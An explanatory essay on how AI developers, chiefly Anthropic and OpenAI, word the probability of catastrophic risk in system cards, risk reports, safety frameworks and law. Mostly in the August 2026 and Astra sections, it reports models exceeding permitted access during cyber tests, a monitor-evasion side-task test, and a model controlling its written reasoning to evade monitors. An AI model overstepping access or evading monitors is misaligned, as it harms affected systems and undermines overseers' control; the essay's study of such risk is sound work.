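# Expressing uncertain probabilities of rare catastrophes in AI safety documentation

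## The documents and the uncertainty they have to express

Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish documents about the dangers of their models. Some of these documents rate how likely the models are to contribute to a catastrophe, by which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, means harm such as a threat to human survival or the destabilization of global systems. The rating is usually a word or short phrase, such as "low". In February 2026, Anthropic assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, would act against its developers' intentions in ways that substantially contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates this risk "very low but not negligible".

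One reader might take that phrase to mean one in a thousand and another one in a million, and neither would be misreading it. "Not negligible" tells readers that the writers thought the risk large enough to matter, but not how large that is. Anthropic (2026) introduced these reports by writing that they "quantify risk across all our deployed models", yet the overall ratings in the February report are all phrases.

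### System cards, safety frameworks and risk reports

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model, reporting its tests, safeguards and remaining risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages and covers subjects from coding ability to biological weapons. Anthropic's own staff ran most of the tests, and outside testers ran others. For catastrophic risk, the card updates Anthropic's latest risk report by stating whether the new model changes that report's assessment.

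A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on severe risks. Anthropic (2026) describes its own, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as voluntary. The company issued the first version in September 2023, and the current one, version 3.4, took effect in July 2026. The policy centres on a table of capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger safeguards. A model reaches one of these thresholds when it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. For such a model, Anthropic plans filters that block dangerous exchanges, checks on any user who gets an exemption, and protection against theft of the model itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists Google and OpenAI alongside Anthropic as developers that test their models against thresholds.

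A capability threshold is different from a probability of harm. Capability tests measure what a model can do, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that this alone cannot express risk, because a very able model behind strong safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker one with none. In the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), reviewers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, accepted Anthropic's rating of the catastrophic risk from its mid-July 2026 models as low. But they doubted the company's position on its early warning threshold, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed it.

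A risk report is a periodic assessment of the catastrophic risk from all of a developer's models together, including some that only its own staff use. Anthropic tried out the form in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described the risk as "very low, but not fully negligible". The company's policy now calls for a new report every three to six months.

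The policy also sets out who writes and reviews each report. Specialists inside the company assess the risks and draft the text, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for developing and releasing models. The board of directors and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report after that decision. They have to approve the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the risk one developer adds to what others already cause. Absolute risk is the total risk if all developers acted alike. In February, Anthropic's staff judged that "very low but not negligible" applied to both kinds of risk.

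At least 200 employees get the full text of a risk report, and the public gets a version with some passages removed. Outside reviewers see more than the public, on terms that vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal text of the August 2026 report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of their review, but it removed nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. For the review of automated research, published two weeks later, METR also had extensive data beyond the report. Anthropic could remove non-public information from that review, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. These terms affect how much weight a reader can give a reviewer's agreement. Ziosi and colleagues cite studies of earlier audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor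 and could sometimes block bad results, and they list independence among the field's unsolved problems.

Decisions about releasing a model, adding safeguards or continuing development depend on these assessments. In the February report, Anthropic reasoned that the risks were low and that, with this in mind, its work to date passed "a societal cost-benefit test". Such a test compares the size of the costs with the size of the benefits, so if the costs are described only in words, readers who want to check the comparison have to estimate their size themselves.

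### Probability without a track record

Many familiar probabilities are estimated by counting past events. An insurer knows roughly how many drivers in a thousand will crash this year from how many crashed last year. No AI system has yet caused a global catastrophe, so there are no past cases to count, and nobody can repeat next year thousands of times to see how often one happens. The probability of such an event is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a person expects it given the evidence.

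A choice between two bets can put a number on how likely someone thinks an event is. One bet wins a prize if the event happens. The other wins the same prize if a blind draw from a jar of a thousand balls, one red and the rest white, produces the red ball. If they prefer to bet on the event, they think it is more likely than one in a thousand. If they prefer the jar, they think it is less likely, and the experimenter can add white balls until they no longer care which bet they get. The proportion of red balls at that point is their probability.

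A degree of belief still has to be based on evidence. For the rating of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's staff described eight pathways by which sabotage by the model might lead towards a catastrophe. For each, they estimated how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult that would be, then listed what stood in the way, such as monitoring or the model's apparent lack of any inclination to misbehave. Degrees of belief must also follow the rules of probability, so a disaster that needs two things to go wrong cannot be more likely than either of them alone. Within those limits, two well-informed people can reach different numbers from the same evidence without either making a mistake, unlike two people counting the same crashes.

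A dam is a more ordinary example of the same difficulty. Suppose one has stood for fifty years without failing, and a town below it wants to know the chance that it fails next year. That chance is plainly not zero. The fifty-year record makes high yearly risks unlikely but does little to distinguish among low ones. In the table below, the middle column gives the chance that a dam with a given yearly risk would survive fifty years. The last column assumes that a failure would kill 10,000 people.

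| Yearly chance of failure | Chance of fifty years without a failure | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 61% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.5% | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 0.01 |

The dam's clean record is weak evidence against a yearly failure probability of one in a hundred. It hardly distinguishes one in a thousand from one in a million, because a dam with either risk would very probably have survived. Intuition does not help much either, because both numbers mean the dam will almost certainly be there next year, and it is hard for someone living in the town to feel the difference. Yet one risk means an average of ten deaths a year and the other means one death a century, which may well settle whether the town should pay to strengthen the dam.

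Suppose the engineer reports a yearly failure risk of one in a million when the true risk is one in a thousand. A weather forecaster who was wrong by that much would be found out within weeks. The engineer has a 95% chance of seeing another fifty years pass without a failure, and each of those years will seem to confirm the estimate. Real dam engineers can detect such errors because there are many dams. Among a hundred similar dams, each with a yearly risk of one in a thousand, about five would fail in fifty years, which would reveal the error. AI developers have no such collection of comparable cases, and they replace their models so often that a year without a catastrophe with one model is only partial evidence about the next.

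Even a simple mistake is hard to notice when risk is expressed in words, since "low" and "very low" look equally reasonable. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which had described the risk from misaligned behaviour as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the detailed section. The mismatch exposed the mistake. If both passages had contained the wrong word, readers would have had little evidence of the mistake.

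### Probability, expected harm and confidence

The last column of the table gives the expected harm, not a probability. Expected harm is the probability of each outcome multiplied by how bad that outcome would be, summed over the possible outcomes. With probabilities p₁, p₂, … and harms h₁, h₂, …, it is p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + …. A dam above a city can have a much larger expected harm than a dam above an empty field, even if the city dam has only a one in ten thousand chance of failing and the other is quite likely to fail.

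The word "risk" is used with more than one of these meanings. In safety standards, as Ziosi and colleagues explain, the level of risk is some combination of likelihood and severity, whereas in everyday speech "the risk of rain" is just a probability. "Low risk" could therefore mean that a catastrophe is improbable, or that it is improbable enough given how severe it would be. The second claim is much stronger, since even a one-in-a-thousand probability of a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people amounts to 100,000 expected deaths.

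Anthropic's staff use both ideas. In a footnote to the February report, they supposed that sabotage by AI models raised the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half, and concluded that the expected harm of the sabotage would be about half that of the catastrophe. This reasoning is sound whatever the original likelihood was. The sabotage adds one in two thousand if the original likelihood was one in a thousand, and one in two million if it was one in a million. A reader can therefore use the footnote to compare the two dangers, but not to work out the size of either. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) labels the steps of the argument more clearly. One is a claim about probability, that a certain kind of hidden misalignment is "very unlikely", and another is a claim that "expected harm" from known misalignment is low.

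Confidence is the strength of the evidence behind a probability, as distinct from the probability itself. Suppose engineers estimate that two dams each have a one in ten thousand chance of failing. One has sensors throughout, yearly inspections and hundreds of well-studied similar dams to compare it with. The other has had a single visit from someone who thought it looked sound. One more inspection would barely change the estimate for the first dam but might change the estimate for the second enormously, so a town with a fixed budget would do well to spend its inspection money on the second.

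Confidence and probability are distinct, but they affect each other. Suppose an engineer calculates a yearly risk of one in a million from the original drawings, then learns of a one-in-ten chance that the builders ignored the drawings, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The engineer should now report a probability of 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.001, or about one in ten thousand. That is a hundred times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the calculation does not apply. Doubt about a very small estimate tends to push the estimate up, because the true risk can be much further above it than below it.

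This makes one of Anthropic's recent changes hard to interpret. In the September 2026 system card, Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing "increased uncertainty" after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests. The staff may have reasoned like the engineer with the doubtful drawings, so that their probability rose, or they may have kept the same best estimate and trusted it less. The remedy could depend on which happened, since a higher probability is a reason for stronger safeguards, while a less certain one is first of all a reason to investigate. Anthropic had kept the two apart in February, when it rated the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". That wording gives no number, but it lets readers see that there are two judgements.

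The phrase "very low but not negligible" does not imply any particular number. Anthropic treats "low" as worse than "very low", so the ratings have an order, but the two could differ by a factor of two or a thousand. Anyone who wants to write a better statement can begin with what developers already publish, then define the event, work out how small a probability the evidence can support, and collect and combine expert estimates. After that, they can choose between words and numbers, give a range and a level of confidence, add a comparison that gives the figure some scale, test the finished text on readers, and judge how much such a statement can tell them.

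## What developers state about catastrophic risk

Anthropic grades in words how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. OpenAI grades how capable a model is, then states whether the model's safeguards are good enough for release. Readers can easily confuse the two ratings because OpenAI's "High" and Anthropic's "low" look like points on the same scale.

### Anthropic's first rating, October 2025

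Anthropic's first rating was of the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, and it rated the same risk for Claude Opus 4.6 a few months later. Anthropic (2025) described the risk for Opus 4 as "very low, but not completely negligible" in the report's summary and as "very low but not negligible" a few pages later. In the announcement, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called it "not fully negligible". The three phrases presumably mean the same thing. But if the summary had given 0.1% and the introduction 0.2%, someone would have asked which was right.

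The staff also explained that they gave no number because they did not think they understood the pathways to harm well enough to "reach a consensus on a precise probabilistic estimate". That is a good reason not to publish a single exact figure, but a weaker reason to publish no figures at all, since a wide range or a list of individual estimates requires neither precision nor agreement.

They were more forthcoming about confidence, calling themselves "reasonably confident" in the overall assessment and "moderately confident" that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals. They said the rating depended on the model's limited abilities, its apparent lack of dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and the company's monitoring and security. They added that the risk might rise substantially if any one of these weakened substantially.

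In one test of its abilities, Opus 4 had to complete a harmful side task alongside an ordinary one without a monitor noticing. When it reasoned in writing before acting, it could not avoid mentioning the side task. The staff also found that it often made clear errors on tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work. A model with these weaknesses would struggle to carry out a long, secret plan. But both weaknesses were likely to fade in later models, and the staff expected to need much stronger assessments and safeguards soon.

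The rating was slightly out of date when it appeared. The staff had relied mostly on evidence up to 20 August 2025. They judged that the rating also covered Claude Opus 4.1, but not Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, newer models that Anthropic had already released.

### Four ratings in February 2026

Four months later, Anthropic extended the exercise to all its models and to four dangers. It again rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". It rated as "very low" the risk from automated research, in which AI speeds up a field such as weapons development or AI itself enough to upset the balance of power. Its main reason was that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from being able to do all the work involved.

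The other two ratings concerned chemical and biological weapons. For known weapons, which a small group with few resources might try to make with a model's help, the rating was "very low but not negligible". That rating depended heavily on Anthropic's filters and other safeguards. For new weapons, which could be far deadlier than past catastrophes such as COVID-19, the rating was "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The staff thought Opus 4.6 could not yet help a well-resourced team make such weapons, but they called the whole scenario "inherently uncertain".

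Directly below the table of ratings, the staff wrote that the risks were "low" for all of these dangers. "Low" is the highest of the four risk grades in the table, but the sentence uses it as a general word covering all four. Someone who read only that sentence would have thought that Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage "low" in February, when the table gave it a lower grade. Six months later, the company did rate it "low", to indicate that the risk had increased.

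On 8 May, METR (2026) published an outside review of the part of the report that rated automated research. The reviewers, who had access to some non-public material, did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Among other problems, they criticised the rigour of the overall argument and the way staff had interpreted results about use of the model. The rating may still be right, but a reader who sees only "very low" cannot tell how well it is supported.

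### "Very low, but higher than for previous models"

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that only certain customers could use, as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

Anthropic's staff reached the rating by splitting the danger into two steps. To cause harm in one of these ways, a model has to attempt a harmful action and succeed despite monitoring and security. If an attempt has probability p and succeeds with probability q, the probability of harm is p × q. The staff considered Mythos Preview the best-aligned model Anthropic had released, which is a reason to lower p. It was also much better at software engineering and cybersecurity, and therefore at getting around restrictions, which is a reason to raise q. People at Anthropic were also giving it more independence than any earlier model, so it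 had more opportunities to do harm. Monitoring had improved, but during development the staff had found errors in their training, monitoring, evaluation and security. They did not think these errors mattered much for Mythos Preview, but wrote that the same standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models".

This reasoning depends heavily on how independently models work. In February, Anthropic's staff described two extreme cases. If models could not reliably do complex technical work and people checked everything closely, a large contribution to catastrophe would be "very unlikely". If models routinely did important technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do, it would be "highly plausible". The April document contains nearly the same passage, except that the impact in the second case would only be "higher". Neither version gives a figure for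 either case, or for where Anthropic stood between them.

The phrase "higher than for previous models" doesn't specify how much higher. If the earlier risk was one in a million, the new one could be one in 900,000 or one in 10,000, and both could still be "very low". The comparison is also inexact because the staff had changed what they were rating. In February they asked about contributions to catastrophic outcomes, including honest mistakes by the model. In April they asked about "significantly harmful outcomes", a broader class of harm, but excluded honest mistakes. They also dropped two of the eight pathways, those in which the model undermines other AI companies or governments, because Mythos Preview was not on general release.

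Three days after publication, the staff amended the document. One edit clarified that a passage about whether Anthropic could keep risks low in future covered only the kinds of alignment failure they had seen in Mythos Preview, not every alignment risk that a future model might bring.

### The June correction and the limits of "very low"

The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published on 9 June, kept the grade at "very low", though its summary mistakenly gave it as "low" until Anthropic corrected the error on 25 June. Anthropic also wrote in the summary that the general release of Fable 5 had created further routes to harm. The card again included both pathways that had been dropped in April.

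Two later cards used the same grade. On 30 June, Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 5 as posing "very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models". The Claude Opus 5 card, dated 24 July, refers to Fable 5, which Anthropic had "assessed as posing very low alignment risk".

The grade "very low" covered Opus 4, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5, although staff had stated at least twice that the risk was rising within that grade. Some change is always invisible on a scale with few grades, but a published upper limit would at least have let readers ask how close the risk was to it. Readers got no warning about this before August.

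The staff also changed their judgement about new biological weapons. In February they thought Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced actors. In June they thought that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". They still judged it to be below the capability threshold for new weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

### August 2026: from "very low" to "low"

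Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the events behind the next change. On 30 July the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had deliberately removed the models' cyber safeguards, and a mistake in setting up an outside company's test environment had given the models internet access. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests, in which the testers had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

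The new risk report came out on 14 August. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, reported that Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents. In the system card of 1 September, Anthropic repeated the new rating and the "increased uncertainty" behind it. The incidents mattered as evidence of how models behave when restrictions get in their way and how reliably developers contain them, though none was anything like a catastrophe.

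Axios also quoted the staff as being "less confident" than in earlier reports about their assessment of Model 2, a more capable model that Anthropic was using internally and did not plan to release. Models were getting nearly everything right on the staff's most concrete tests, so those tests could no longer measure improvements and the staff had to rely more on judgement.

The other ratings also changed but received much less attention. The rating for automated research rose from "very low" in February to "low" by September. Axios reported that Anthropic was seeing signs that its models' abilities in this area were improving faster. In the September card, the staff justified "low" by saying that the model remained well below the company's human researchers and had not pushed the pace of AI development above the existing trend.

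For known chemical and biological weapons, the rating changed from "very low but not negligible" to "low, but still not negligible". The card refers readers to the August report for the reasons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic first released models with these filters in May 2025 but did not run them on chats with contractors until April 2026. One of the main safeguards therefore had a large gap at the time of the February rating.

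Between February and September, three of the four ratings went from some form of "very low" to some form of "low", but the wording does not show whether the three increases were of similar size. For new weapons, the September card reports that the model had not crossed the capability threshold, a judgement the staff held "with some uncertainty".

The August report concludes with a one-word public rating, but its section on misalignment grades numbered claims with terms that include "very unlikely", "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely", "somewhat likely" and "likely". Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe and pervasive misalignment that staff have missed. For the four supporting claims, it uses only the weaker terms "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". The staff were evidently combining several weak reassurances into a stronger one, which is legitimate if the reassurances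 are independent enough of one another.

Anthropic released its next models on 9 November (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Their system card includes an update on alignment risk, which gives the company's latest rating. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the card, discusses the update under the heading "Alignment Risk Update as a Delta", meaning a statement of what had changed. Such an update is quicker to write and read than a full assessment, but readers need the report it amends to make sense of it.

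### A capability threshold and a risk rating in the same document

Anthropic's cards contain both kinds of statement, and the September card's section on known biological weapons shows how much they can differ. To find out whether the model had reached the threshold for helping people who have basic technical training, the staff gave it long virology tasks, on which they considered a score above 0.80 notable. It scored 0.81 and 0.87. On virology questions that included images, it scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. In a third test, it had to design pieces of DNA that could be assembled into dangerous viruses without alerting the companies that make DNA to order. It met all the criteria for one of ten viruses, and the staff had set the lowest level of concern at all ten.

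Experts rated how much the model helped, from 0 to 4. The biologists' median score was 2, which meant that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. The staff concluded that the model's abilities "may cross" the threshold. They admitted that it was difficult to be fully confident either way, and applied the safeguards as if the model had crossed it.

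None of these results is a probability of catastrophe. To derive one from the test scores, someone would have to estimate how many people would try to build a weapon, how often they would get past the filters, how much the model's help would improve their chances, and how often a completed weapon would kill on a catastrophic scale. The tests mainly provide evidence about how much the model would help. The staff's rating, "low, but still not negligible", is a judgement about all these factors together, including the safeguards.

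A rating can change while the threshold finding stays the same. Anthropic was applying its stronger protections against biological misuse to Opus 4.6 in February and to its leading models in September, but the rating had worsened by then. Readers need the rating to judge how dangerous a model is in its current form, but the threshold finding is more useful for deciding how tightly to guard the model against theft, because a stolen copy would have no filters.

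### OpenAI's levels and what "cannot rule out" means

OpenAI grades model capability under its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. The levels that matter for release are High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. The definition does not cover how likely anyone is to launch such an attack.

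On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It had reached the conclusion about Astra the night before the announcement, from a few days of test results and expert opinion.

"Cannot rule out" means that the tests so far have not shown the model to be below the level in question. A developer could say this whether it thought the chance that Astra is Critical was 10% or 90%. It may have to use the phrase because the model did very well, or because the tests were too easy or too few to tell. OpenAI pointed to Astra's strong performance, so in this case the phrase probably meant a fairly high chance, although the phrase alone does not imply one.

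The phrase is useful because it lets a developer act before it is sure. Before it had a final answer, OpenAI tightened access to networks and tools, encrypted and better protected the model, extended monitoring to all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. These steps would have caused some delay if Astra had turned out to be below the Critical level, but waiting would have been worse if the model was Critical and the company had been treating it as an ordinary one.

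On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the level. The model had scored 100% on a test of building attacks from known vulnerabilities. Because Astra might have seen some of those problems in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it discovered and used two previously unknown flaws while doing so. In expert-run tests, it also built a complete attack that broke out of a browser's protections when the browser opened a file, and another that took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

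OpenAI had not previously shown that Astra lacked this ability, but after the new finding it believed that Astra had it. Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level, which requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI said that these safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, with tighter limits on its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

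The change in the finding is a poor guide to the change in risk, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of Astra being Critical was 30% on 7 August and 99% on 1 September. If nothing else had changed, the probability of severe harm from Critical abilities would have roughly tripled. But OpenAI spent those weeks strengthening its safeguards. If it cut the chance of a harmful action getting through by a factor of ten, the probability of harm fell by about two thirds, even though Astra was more likely to be Critical.

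OpenAI did publish percentages about the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also built a test based on an incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. These percentages describe behaviour under test conditions and are not estimates of harm, because the tests don't include the other layers of protection or account for how often real attackers would try.

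OpenAI's release announcement for Astra, *Safety overview* (2026), mostly compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It describes Astra as "significantly more robust" and "better aligned", and reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in simulated office and coding work. OpenAI also disclosed that Astra is worse in one respect. It is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, so it could sometimes evade the monitors that read that reasoning when testers told it to try. The overview gives no probability of severe harm, in numbers or words, but it does indicate that OpenAI considers the remaining risk acceptable.

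### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other developers' frameworks resemble OpenAI's framework more than Anthropic's reports. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Meta's February 2025 framework sorts models into moderate, high and critical according to how much they would help someone carry out a catastrophic scenario, such as a biological weapons attack. A critical model would uniquely make such a scenario possible.

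xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 does contain numbers. The company set itself a limit, for example, of answering fewer than one in twenty of the requests that it wants its models to refuse. That is a measurable target, and outsiders could in principle check it. It is a rate of bad answers, though, and one bad answer may do nothing or may do enormous harm, so it is no more a probability of catastrophe than OpenAI's refusal rates are.

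| Developer | Phrase | Subject of the grade | Definition of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Very low" or "low", sometimes with "not negligible" or a note on uncertainty | Risk that its models contribute to a catastrophe, with safeguards in place | Ordered words, with no numbers beside them in the February 2026 summary |
| OpenAI | High, Critical | What a model can do in an area such as cybersecurity | Written description of the abilities |
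| Google DeepMind (2025) | Critical Capability Level | What a model can do without safeguards | Written description of each level |
| Meta (2025) | Moderate, high, critical | How much a model helps with a catastrophic scenario | Written description of the help |

An advantage of the capability scales is that people who disagree about whether Astra is Critical can look up the definition and argue about test results, while they would have much less to go on if they disagreed about whether a risk is "low" or "very low". But Anthropic is trying to say how likely things are to go badly wrong, which is what most outsiders care about.

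### What the EU Code and California's law require

Neither of the main sets of rules requires developers to publish a numerical probability. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published by the European Commission in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk, the Code's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. They may express these estimates in numbers, words or both, and present them as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. The Code's examples range from a single word, such as "moderate", to a grid that pairs a percentage range with a range of damage in euros.

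These rules allow developers to state risk as "low", as Anthropic does, or as a probability. The Code also requires them to define risk tiers in advance so that they can decide what is acceptable. These tiers must be based on what models can do, and developers may add estimates of risk. Like the companies' own frameworks, the Code therefore gives more weight to capability thresholds than to probabilities.

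California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law does not prescribe a format for the results.

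SB 53 also forbids developers to make a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to a million dollars for a violation.

A rule against misleading statements could encourage companies to make vague ones. If a company published a probability of one in a million and its own staff's estimates averaged one in a thousand, a court could compare the two figures. If the company had published "very low" instead, its lawyers could argue that one in a thousand is very low. The good-faith exception reduces this problem by protecting honest estimates that later prove wrong, but a company's lawyers may still prefer the vaguer wording. The rule probably has more force against false claims about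 safeguards, such as a claim that filters cover all traffic, because anyone with access to the records can check whether the filters were running.

Anthropic handles its legal duties in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers both the California law and the EU Code. The February risk report uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, not a legal definition. The term may therefore describe different events in a summary the company publishes to comply with SB 53 than in a rating in one of its risk reports.

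## Defining the event the probability refers to

If Anthropic replaced "very low" with "one in ten thousand", readers still would not know what the number was the probability of. The writer first has to specify what counts as the event, over what period, which models could cause it, whether the figure is for marginal or absolute risk, and how well the safeguards work. Changing one of these can multiply the figure by ten or more, even if nobody's beliefs about AI have changed.

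### Scenarios, likelihoods and consequences

In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, the nuclear risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick (1981) treated a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each thing that can go wrong gives a triplet of a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x, and the risk is the whole list, R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}. Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common formula "probability times consequence" because it can make a likely minor accident look the same as a rare disaster.

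The table below applies their definition to an imaginary AI developer over one year. The figures are invented, and at most one of the scenarios can happen.

| Scenario | Deaths | Chance in the year | Chance of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on hospitals | 200 | 2% | 2.052% |
| Engineered outbreak in one region | 2 million | 0.05% | 0.052% |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 billion | 0.002% | 0.002% |

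The last column adds up the probabilities, starting from the bottom row. Kaplan and Garrick plotted totals like these against the damage and called the result a risk curve. This developer could truthfully give the probability of "a catastrophe" as 2%, 0.05% or 0.002%, depending on how many deaths count as one. The smallest figure matters more than its size suggests, because the pandemic accounts for 20,000 expected deaths a year and the cyberattack for four.

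Critics of a 1975 study of reactor accidents objected that any list of accident scenarios is incomplete, because nobody can think of everything that might go wrong. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding an entry called "other" and asking what probability the evidence supports for it. Anthropic's staff faced the same objection in August 2026, when they argued that their eight pathways to harm were sufficient. Mowshowitz (2026) disagreed in the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, arguing that a developer prepared for eight listed dangers has learned little about how it would cope with an unlisted one. An explicit figure for "other" would at least show how much risk the staff think comes from pathways they did not list.

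### How many deaths make a catastrophe

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, without setting a threshold in deaths or dollars. Its references to threats to human survival and destabilised global systems suggest a very high bar, but readers have to guess where it is.

California's legislators set a much lower one. Under SB 53, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to one of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

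- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or commits what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A California Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier draft gave the threshold as more than 100 people. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, uses a threshold of 100 deaths in a model bill that would make developers liable for catastrophic harm without proof of fault.

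Researchers who survey experts tend to use far higher thresholds. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and see one another's anonymous reasoning in between. The 272 experts estimated the chance of outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used a higher threshold still. It defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, about 800 million people, within five years, according to one of its organisers in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The participants were subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions (*Announcing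 "Forecasting Existential Risks"*).

| Source | Deaths needed | Other ways to qualify | Time limit on the harm | Deaths relative to SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50, counting serious injuries | Over $1 billion in property damage | A single incident | 1 |
| Future of Life Institute | 100 | 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or major disruption of critical infrastructure | One event or any 12 months | 2 |
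| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million | Over $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm to civilisation | Late 2025 to late 2030 | 20,000 |
| Persuasion Tournament | About 800 million | None | Any five years | 16 million |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No figure | Existential threat or destabilisation of global systems | None | Unknown |

The death threshold in SB 53 is just over four orders of magnitude lower than the Delphi study's and just over seven lower than the tournament's. Human extinction, which the tournament's forecasters considered separately, would add another order of magnitude. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an event that only just meets the threshold means about 0.05 expected deaths under SB 53 and 800,000 under the tournament's definition.

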